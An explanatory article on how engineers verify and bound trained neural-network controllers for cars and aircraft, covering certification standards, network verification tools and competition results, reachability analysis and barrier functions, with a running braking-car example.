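# Verifying and bounding learned autonomous systems, and what the testing of self-driving cars taught about military autonomy

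## What a learned controller is and what it means to show that one is safe

Cars, aircraft and weapons increasingly steer themselves with software that was trained rather than written line by line. Engineers train a neural network on recorded data, or let it improve by trial and error in a simulator, and the resulting program controls braking, turning or climbing. Verifying such a system means showing that it will never do certain dangerous things. Bounding it means restricting what it can do, or where it can operate, so that a fault in the trained part does less harm. Developers of self-driving cars have had to attempt both on public roads, and writers on defence often expect autonomous weapons to face similar difficulties.

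A controller is a program that reads measurements and issues commands. The state is the set of numbers that describes the machine and its surroundings at one moment, in enough detail to predict what happens next, given the command. For a car closing on an obstacle, distance and speed are often enough. Each command changes the state, the sensors measure the new state, and the controller uses those measurements to compute its next command. Together, the controller, sensors, machine and surroundings form a closed loop. Small errors can build up in this loop, because a slightly late command leaves the controller with a slightly worse situation at the next moment.

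A learned controller is a controller whose behaviour comes from training. It is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs score well. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) describes emergency-braking and adaptive cruise controllers for cars built from networks of only fifty to two hundred units. The best-known example in aviation is a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It takes in the position and motion of another aircraft and returns advice on which way to turn. Learned controllers predate the current wave of AI. NASA and Boeing ran a joint programme on neural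 flight control from 1999 to 2009 (*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, 2026).

Most such networks stop changing before anyone uses them. The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls these systems "learned" and reserves "learning" for systems that keep adapting in service. The distinction matters because engineers can examine a frozen network before release and examine each new version again. A network that keeps changing in flight soon differs from the one they examined.

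### A car, an obstacle and two road surfaces

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A learned controller sets its acceleration, which can be at most 2 m/s². Full braking slows the car at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one. If d is the gap in metres, v the speed and a the acceleration, then d shrinks at the rate v, v changes at the rate a, and a lies between −b and 2, where b is 6 or 3 depending on the road.

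A specification is an exact statement of what the system must always or never do. Here it is short: never hit the obstacle, which in symbols is d ≥ 0 at every moment. (A car that comes to rest with its bumper just touching counts as safe, which keeps the arithmetic clean.)

A car that decelerates at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. From 20 m/s, that is 33.3 m on a dry road and 66.7 m on a wet one. If full braking starts 50 m from an obstacle, the car stops almost 17 m short of it on the dry road but hits it at 10 m/s on the wet one.

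### How aviation certifies ordinary software

Suppose an engineer had written the braking program by hand. One requirement might be to command full braking whenever the gap is no more than the stopping distance plus five metres. One line of code would compare the two numbers, and a few tests would place the car just inside and just outside the threshold. A reviewer could trace the requirement to the line of code that implements it and the test results that check it.

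Aviation has formalised this in DO-178C, a software standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. An FAA advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), accepts the standard as one way to satisfy the regulations on airborne software. Developers must do more work when a failure could have worse effects. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E, which has no objectives to meet, covers software with no effect on safety. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind the standard, counts 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B and 63 for Level C.

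The scheme requires traceability throughout. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that each requirement must be traceable to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. The tracing goes in both directions because, according to NASA's software handbook, working forwards from the requirements reveals missing functions, and working backwards from the code reveals functions that nobody asked for, which can matter as much as missing ones in an aircraft.

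A second check, structural coverage, backs up the first. The developer runs the tests derived from the requirements and records which statements and branches of the program they execute. If a branch never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be in the program.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The code that runs a neural network is short. It repeats multiplications and additions, and it looks much the same whether the network brakes a car or recognises a runway. Everything particular to the task is in the weights, and no single weight corresponds to any requirement. In the words of the FAA roadmap, "the implementation is learned, rather than designed". An engineer can still write requirements for the aircraft and for the system within it, but can't break them down any further, because the next level is thousands of numbers produced by training.

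Code coverage also fails, because a developer can honestly meet the objective for a neural network and learn almost nothing from it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, quote an earlier finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. Every input goes through the same multiplications, so a single test exercises all of them.

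One might try to treat the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C allows for. But then the developer must verify all the behaviour that results from the contents of the file. That is feasible for a modest table of settings, and Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network that people cannot read. (Mathematical proof attempts something close to it for small networks, by computation instead of human review.)

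Dmitriev and colleagues did find a way for a frozen network to comply with the existing standard at Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. The network complies because the standard is less strict at that level, so its compliance is little evidence that anyone understands it. The same approach cannot be used for software that could bring an aircraft down.

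Practice so far has been consistent with this. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function runs on a small neural network and is Level D, and the pilot can ignore its recommendation. Collins documented the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed to a method of compliance based on that evidence. The European regulator, EASA, has said that it will initially accept no learned components at Levels A or B.

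A dedicated standard is being written, but its publication date has slipped. In August 2025 the slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. The working-group page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first issue will go no higher than Level C and will cover only networks that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It will not cover controllers trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), though a report on what the standard lacks for them is due in mid-2027. The gap is therefore widest for controllers whose mistakes could kill, which are the kind considered here.

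The US aerospace trade body AIA considers the gap less serious, and holds that current certification will be "largely suitable" for frozen learned systems. Its members want to sell such systems, but its position has some merit. The FAA also expects its underlying regulations to be adequate, since these require only that equipment perform its intended function and that any failures be mitigated to an acceptable level. But it considers the existing guidance on how to show this for software and complex hardware inadequate. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, likewise recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

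### Correct is not the same as safe

Even for ordinary software, a complete set of traces shows only that the code meets its requirements, which may themselves be inadequate. Suppose the hand-written braking program has a simpler requirement, to start full braking when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the gap falls to 40 m. The code does exactly that and every test passes. The car stops with almost 7 m to spare on a dry road, but on a wet road it hits the obstacle at more than 12 m/s, even though the software still meets its requirement.

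Two different checks are at stake. Verification compares a system, or a model of it, with its specification. Formal verification does so by mathematical proof, for every input in a stated set. Validation asks whether the specification and the model fit the real need and the real world. The 40 m program passes verification, and it fails validation because whoever chose the number was thinking of dry tarmac. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", meaning data they hold back in order to tune a network. That is a different matter.)

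Holloway shows how heavily DO-178C depends on this division of labour. The standard rests on the assumption, never quite stated in its text, that confidence in the software's correctness is enough to justify confidence that it will not contribute to unsafe conditions. This holds only if a separate safety process has found the hazards and the requirements given to the programmers are adequate. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a fuller reconstruction of the argument written for the FAA, lists reliance on the outside safety process and on the system requirements first among its observations on whether the standard's reasoning is adequate.

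Training also makes validation harder. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that much of what designers want from a learned controller is never written down as a requirement and instead emerges from the training data. If the data include few wet roads, the controller has in effect been specified for dry roads, but no document states that limit for a reviewer to object to.

A safe component also does not guarantee a safe system. Tran and Xiang distinguish specifications for the network alone from specifications for the closed loop. The first kind restricts the network's outputs for given inputs, for example by requiring full braking whenever the measured gap is under 70 m and the speed is 20 m/s. The second restricts the states that the machine may enter, as d ≥ 0 does. A car whose network provably meets its specification could still crash if the sensor read the gap as 15 m longer than it was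 or the obstacle came into view too late. Conversely, a network that occasionally gives a bad command can be part of a safe car if another part reliably overrides it.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* about the much larger models now entering vehicles and drones. A strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system stays within its limits. Even a proved property of the model gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to the system's requirements and to assumptions about the system's environment.

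System-level safety requirements are hardest to translate into requirements for perception. "Do not collide" is easy to state about cars and obstacles, but a camera network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula that identifies exactly which images contain a pedestrian. Tran and Xiang call this translation nontrivial, and they think it unreasonable to expect formal models of the environments in which these systems operate.

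### What one would have to know about the braking car

To be sure that d never falls below zero, an engineer would need to know what the network commands at every gap and speed it could meet, including those that were not tested. The engineer would also need limits on the error in the measured gap and on the delay between measurement and braking force, since at 20 m/s each tenth of a second uses up 2 m. The value of b matters more than either. The calculations above assume a worst case of 3 m/s², which would not hold on ice.

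A controller can meet the specification only from some starting states. On a wet road, for example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with less than 66.7 m of clear road ahead will hit the obstacle whatever its controller does. Anyone claiming that a controller is safe therefore has to state which starting states the claim covers, and something outside the controller, such as the range of the sensors or a speed limit, has to keep the car within them.

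Engineers can use four kinds of evidence to answer these questions. Mathematical proof can establish what a network does for every input in a stated set, or what a model of the whole closed loop does from every starting state in a stated set. Monitoring in operation uses a checked program to track the running system and switch to a simpler, verified controller when safety would otherwise be lost. Operating limits confine the system to conditions in which the assumptions behind the other evidence hold, such as dry roads and speeds below a set limit. Testing measures how often the real system, or a simulation of it, fails, and can expose wrong assumptions about sensors or tyres on which a proof would depend.

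## Proving a property of a neural network

A tester can try a million pairs of gap and speed on the braking network and still miss the one that makes the car speed up, whereas a proof covers every pair in a stated range.

Proving a property of any neural network N means choosing a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, then showing that N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the car, X might contain all measured gaps from 0 to 70 m at a speed of 20 m/s, and Y all commands that brake at close to full strength. Many tools search for a counterexample, an input in X that produces an output outside Y, as Mandal, Amir and colleagues explain in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024). An engineer can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If the search rules out every counterexample, the property holds.

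The search is hard because each unit in the network can be on or off, so every added unit doubles the number of cases. Most networks that people try to verify use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum arriving at the unit. The unit is on when z is positive, passing z through unchanged, and is otherwise off, outputting 0. If someone fixed in advance which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard software could settle the question quickly. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of on and off.

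### A network with two units

A simple example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two units, and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1, but a verification tool must prove the property using only the weights.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit in turn. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is correct but too wide to prove that y stays below 1.5. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as independent, although the first reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

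The next step is to split on the sign of x. If x lies between 0 and 1, the first unit gives at most 1 and the second gives 0, so y is at most 1. If x lies between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives at most 1, so y is again at most 1. These two cases cover all of X, so the property holds.

This procedure is called branch-and-bound. A tool computes bounds, and if they are too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem, either by cutting the input range in two or by treating "on" and "off" for some unit as separate cases. It discards every case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. It usually also tests concrete inputs in case one is a counterexample. Splitting helps because fixing one unit narrows the ranges of the others, many of which then turn out to be always on or always off.

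Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits a proof needs. Linear bound propagation, which the strongest tools use, keeps each unit's output between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so y is at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2, which is 1. The x cancels because the lines keep track of how both units depend on the same input, and the proof needs no split. In a deep network, the slack between the lines builds up from layer to layer, and the tool still has to split.

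A method that only computes bounds is incomplete, meaning that it may return "unknown" for a property that holds. A complete method always returns a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time, but the time needed can be impractically long. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the French tool PyRAT as complete in this sense on ReLU networks. Both kinds of method should be sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved.

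### The collision-avoidance networks

The field's standard test uses neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. The system selects a network based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five options, which are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to either side at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

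Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of encounters covers the continuous range between them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to cover all of it. Their program extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear problems, and lets a unit's input and output disagree for a while as it looks for a solution. It repairs the disagreements one by one and splits on a unit only after five repairs to that unit. Often, once it had split on about a tenth of the units, the tighter bounds settled all the others. On eight simple trial questions with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. (*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) carries the method over to convolutional networks, the usual design for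 images.)

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the kind an aviation engineer might ask for:

- If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.
- If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Two versions of this property held for all 42 networks tested, after about eight hours for one and three and a half for the other.
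- If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. This held for the one network tested, after more than five hours.
- If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn. Reluplex reached no answer.
- If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network advises either "clear of conflict" or another weak left. This was false. The counterexample took 11 hours to find and confirmed a mismatch with the lookup table that simulations had already hinted at, and the team planned to retrain the network.

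Even the properties that hold concern only one piece of advice at a time. Other methods are needed to analyze the closed loop and determine whether two aircraft stay apart when one of them follows the advice second after second.

The long running times have a theoretical explanation. Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast. The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a list of clauses with three alternatives each. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true alternative. A single ReLU can evaluate a clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one alternative is true and 0 when none is. One can therefore build any such puzzle into a network,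 so a fast method for checking all networks would also solve all the puzzles quickly. The theorem covers only the worst case and doesn't establish how hard it is to check the networks that engineers work with.

### What the tools can do now

Since 2020, an annual competition has run verification tools on the same problems, with time limits and on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of about two minutes each, and mostly within seconds. The property that took Reluplex 110 hours holds for all 45 networks, and PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each. The property about strong turns, on which Reluplex ran out of time, is false, and the winning tool found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds. Some of the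 gain comes from graphics processors, but most of these problems are now easy even for several of the weaker tools.

Thirteen tools competed in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, answered 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and similar stored numbers) to 138 million. The winner's results on some of the tasks were as follows.

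| Task | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, small pixel changes | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, pixel changes | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photographs, small pixel changes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, pixel changes | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

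The difficulty of a question depends on more than the network's size. The winner answered all 18 questions about the largest network, some of which let only a single pixel vary, but failed on more than a third of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. A wider set X leaves more units undecided, and transformers contain operations that straight lines approximate poorly.

The 94% figure depends on which questions were included, so it is not the chance that a tool can verify a given network. Almost a third of the questions concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, but the people who proposed several of the image tasks had removed the questions that simple methods could answer. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, shows how much splitting contributes. It produced 544 proofs, while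 the winner produced 1,982.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 of these, partly because of a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and the winner one. A bad counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof could put an unsafe controller into service. False proofs are also harder to catch, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can expose one only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT, for example, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer questions in the table, while the winner reported 123. ACT had ten wrong answers elsewhere, and it is unclear from the contest whether all 200 proofs are right, because the proposers had removed nearly all the questions with counterexamples. To help catch false proofs, the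 organisers include some artificial networks with hidden counterexamples or known answers.

The best remedy is for a tool to write its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Until tools do this, anyone who bases a safety argument on such a result would do well to run two tools that share little code.

### Images have no specification

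The ACAS Xu properties are easy to state because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a camera network, nobody can define the set of images that contain a pedestrian. Without that input set X, the property can't be stated formally, so more computing power would not help prove it.

Researchers usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. They take an image that the network labels correctly and try to prove that the label stays the same for every image made by changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε. In the transformer task, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Such a proof rules out one kind of sabotage, in which an attacker adds faint noise to the image. It doesn't cover images that differ more from the chosen ones. If a pedestrian takes half a step to the left, many pixels change by far more than ε, although the scene means the same to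 a driver.

Even this weaker property often fails. The traffic-sign networks in the table recognise between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. The winner found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness questions about them, and no tool proved a single one. (The allowed changes there ran from 1 to 15 brightness steps.)

One way to supply the missing specification is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. Feiyang Cai and colleagues contributed a task of this kind that is close to the braking example. A generator network draws a road image with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four further numbers vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Together they form one network with five inputs, and the specification is that the estimated distance must be close to the chosen one. The winner settled 20 of the 21 questions, 12 of them by finding counterexamples.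 A related task treats an aircraft's taxiing controller in the same way, with the aircraft's position and heading on the taxiway as inputs, and nine tools answered all 60 questions. These properties are much more meaningful than robustness to noise. But the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it excludes low sun or a trailer with an odd outline if the generator never draws them. Validation is still needed to show that the generator's images match what the camera will see.

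Another task is to determine whether a network still recognises an object when the camera shifts or turns slightly in a detailed three-dimensional model of a room. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. Some of those counterexamples may be images that no camera position would produce, because the task lets each pixel vary separately within its range. The idea is sound, but the range of movement is still far too small to be useful, because a robot moves further between two frames.

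### Rounding errors

The proof for the two-unit network treated x as a real number with unlimited digits. Computers typically use floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after every step. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give results that differ in the last digit. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two processors that add numbers in different orders, and a property that holds for real numbers may fail on the chip in the car.

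The verification tool also rounds numbers, because Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic instead of exact fractions, which would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation when the error exceeded one millionth. They said this raised confidence in the results without guaranteeing them.

In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both were counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has to meet the specification exactly, on one fixed version of the software, before it can overrule a proof. The organisers concede that this makes borderline results repeatable but does not make them valid on every machine.

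For most controllers this limit matters less than the others. If the bound is 1 and the requirement is 1.5, rounding in the last few digits will not close the gap. An engineer can specify a margin and separately show that the rounding error on the actual hardware stays within it. Some tools also allow for rounding in their own bounds. PyRAT's developers claim this for ordinary processors, though the competition's fastest results on large networks rely on graphics processors. Rounding is a danger for proofs with almost no margin, and readers cannot identify those proofs from a report that states only "proved".

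### Size, and networks built to be checked

Perception networks in vehicles process streams of full-size images. The closest task in the competition uses YOLO, a family of networks that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. To make it verifiable, the proposers replaced its main part with a much smaller network and cut the input to 52 by 52 pixels. Even a one-megapixel camera delivers about 370 times as many pixels. The property was also weak, requiring only that at least one box still show the same object after small pixel changes. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. The transformers were also cut down to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of their ordinary test images correctly, which is too low for use in a car.

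Two of the tools, NNV and n2v, can handle larger networks by running them on samples and deriving a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability. This method is closer to testing than to proof.

A network can also be trained to be easy to verify. In certified training, the computer calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all small changes to each training example. It then adjusts the weights until even the worst case within those bounds is acceptable, which also tightens the bounds.

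For his entry to the competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and tested each on 10,000 images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one network labelled 84% of the images correctly, and for 66% the tool also proved that no change of up to two brightness steps would alter the correct label. When the allowed change rose to eight steps, a network of the same design labelled only 57% correctly, and the tool proved robustness for 35%. Robustness of this kind substantially reduces accuracy. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate at 85%, but the tool proved robustness for only 60% of the images, at least partly because it ran out of time on 14% of them, twice as often as with the first network.

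Control networks are easier to verify, because they have few inputs and often need few units. Mandal and colleagues trained a controller that steers one spacecraft to dock with another, and planned for verification from the start. They cut each of the two hidden layers from 256 units to 20 and replaced a smooth activation function with ReLU, which most verification tools support. The smaller network could still learn the manoeuvre. But they also simplified the task by starting the spacecraft within 5 m of its target instead of 150 m, and were still working on returning to longer distances.

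## Proving that the whole system stays safe

Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. But an aircraft that follows the networks' advice second after second can still collide with another.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched for collisions under conditions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft turned at once and at exactly the advised rate, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran worked backwards from the states that count as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet (about 150 m) apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these states into 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, kept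 only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice assumed for that second, and repeated the step. A chain of steps that leads back beyond the system's range of about 18.5 km shows that two aircraft can start that far apart and still collide. Bak and Tran rounded each state to a grid point before passing it to the networks, so they had only a finite number of inputs to check.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks, without the rounding, also led to collisions from the same starting points. In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get away. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few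 seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Those two numbers describe the same direction, but they are far apart as inputs to the network.

Random testing finds some of these failures and misses others. With both aircraft at the same altitude, there were on average 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters. Across 150 million encounters, the system's own aircraft was never flying faster than 452 feet per second when it failed, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that it never collides, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. That range starts at about 1,100 km/h, well above an airliner's cruising speed, and the proof covers only the version of the system that rounds its inputs.

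### Reachable sets

Most tools work forwards from a set of starting states, for example all gaps from 95 to 105 m and all speeds from 19 to 21 m/s. They compute the reachable set, which contains all the states that the system can get into from there within a given time. The tool first bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in the starting set, using the methods for single networks. It then works out where the equations of motion could take the car before the next command, and encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box. That shape is the starting set for the next round. If none of the shapes contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how the network verifier α,β-CROWN computes one round for the network and the motion together.

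The shapes have to contain every state the system can reach, so they usually contain some that it can't. This excess can grow quickly. Suppose a controller halves a car's speed error every second. The error x starts between −1 and 1 m/s, so the correction, −x/2, lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that keeps only these two ranges has to add them, which gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the error after one second. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten seconds the true error is within ±0.001 m/s, but the computed range has grown to about ±58 m/s, because the two ranges don't record that the correction always has the opposite sign to the error.

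Better tools use shapes that at least approximately preserve such relations. They also split the starting set and follow each piece separately, which takes longer and becomes impractical when many state variables are uncertain.

An annual competition compares these tools on closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives this year's results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. At least one tool found a proof or a counterexample for ten of the 12, although for a vertical collision-avoidance system the tools had to fix the pilot's reaction in advance. The selection below shows how widely the difficulty varies across benchmarks.

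| Task | State variables | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a slowing car | 6 | 5 s | Proved by all four tools | 0.1–3 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Proved by two | 33 s and 58 min |
| Airplane staying level and on course | 12 | 2 s | Refuted by three | 2–7 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Proved by two | 2 and 7 min |
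| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 6 s | Proved by all four | 2–33 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | Proved by one, for a smaller starting set | 4 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved as posed | – |

Systems with few state variables can still be hard to verify. The docking task has only four, and random simulations of it look stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. The cart is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tools go through hundreds of rounds and add some error in each. Robust training greatly reduced CORA's verification time for the robot controller, from almost seven minutes to about two seconds.

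Progress has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools on the same 12 benchmarks, and the four that returned in 2026 proved and refuted essentially the same things, some faster. None of the controllers has more than a thousand units, and the results cover only short periods. The cruise-control result assumes that each car's starting speed is known to within 0.2 m/s. It covers five seconds, and a driver needs a guarantee that lasts longer.

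### A function that stays above zero

A barrier function provides such a guarantee without following the system through time. It is a function h of the system's state, chosen so that every state where h is at least zero is safe. If the system starts in one of these states, and the controller's next action keeps h from decreasing whenever h reaches zero, then h never becomes negative and the system stays safe, however long it runs.

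For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the gap, v the speed and b the deceleration under full braking. It is the room that would be left over after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, h is 16.7 m on the dry road, where b is 6 m/s², and −16.7 m on the wet one, where b is 3. Because v²/(2b) is never negative, d is at least zero whenever h is.

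The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so h changes at rate −v(1 + a/b). h stays constant under full braking, when a equals −b, and falls under any weaker braking. A controller that could react instantly would therefore have to brake fully only when h is zero.

A real controller acts at intervals. If it holds the acceleration a for T seconds and the car doesn't stop in that time, the car covers vT + aT²/2 metres and h falls by (1 + a/b) times that distance. To show that h never falls below zero, one has to prove that for every gap and speed with h ≥ 0, the network chooses an acceleration a such that

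(1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2) ≤ h.

(If the car would stop within the interval, its stopping distance at the chosen braking, v²/(2|a|), only needs to be at most d.) Full braking always satisfies the condition because it makes the left side zero. On the wet road at 20 m/s, with a new command every tenth of a second, the network may let the car roll if h is at least 2 m, and may accelerate at the full 2 m/s² if h is at least 3.35 m. The car could also check each command against the same inequality while driving.

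The motion of the car is now contained in the inequality, and what is left to prove concerns a single output of the network.

Barrier functions show that a system avoids bad states. To show that it also settles at a target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the controller that halves the speed error x at each step, V = x² works because each step divides V by four. Li and colleagues check such conditions by combining the network, the equations of motion and V into one large function, V(state now) − V(state one step later), and proving that it is positive throughout a region. They use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces, and process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. V hardly changes very near the target, so the check allows a small tolerance there.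 Engineers must also confirm that the system can't leave the region on the way to the target.

Finding the function h is often harder than checking it. For one car and one obstacle, h can be derived with school physics. For a machine with a dozen state variables, there may be no known formula that works, in which case researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate and then have to verify that network too.

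### An envelope that one proves once

A newer method reuses the safe rules that control engineers have already worked out for many machines. It relies on differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with continuous motion. In this language, the braking car is a loop with two steps: choose an acceleration, then drive for at most T seconds. The theorem to prove is that if h ≥ 0 at the start, then d ≥ 0 after any number of rounds. The proof uses induction. The condition h ≥ 0 holds at the start, and the calculation above shows that one round preserves it if the chosen acceleration satisfies the inequality, so it holds after every round. A condition that each round preserves is called an invariant. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks each step of the proof.

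The proof models the controller as a control envelope, the set of all commands that the inequality allows, so the theorem holds for any controller that stays within it. VerSAILLE, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), connects such an envelope to a trained network. It derives from the envelope a formula that separates permitted commands from forbidden ones. A network verifier then has to show that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state that satisfies the invariant. If the verifier shows this, the theorem about unlimited time also holds for the network. Only the verifier has to analyze the network's weights, and it can do so without calculating any motion.

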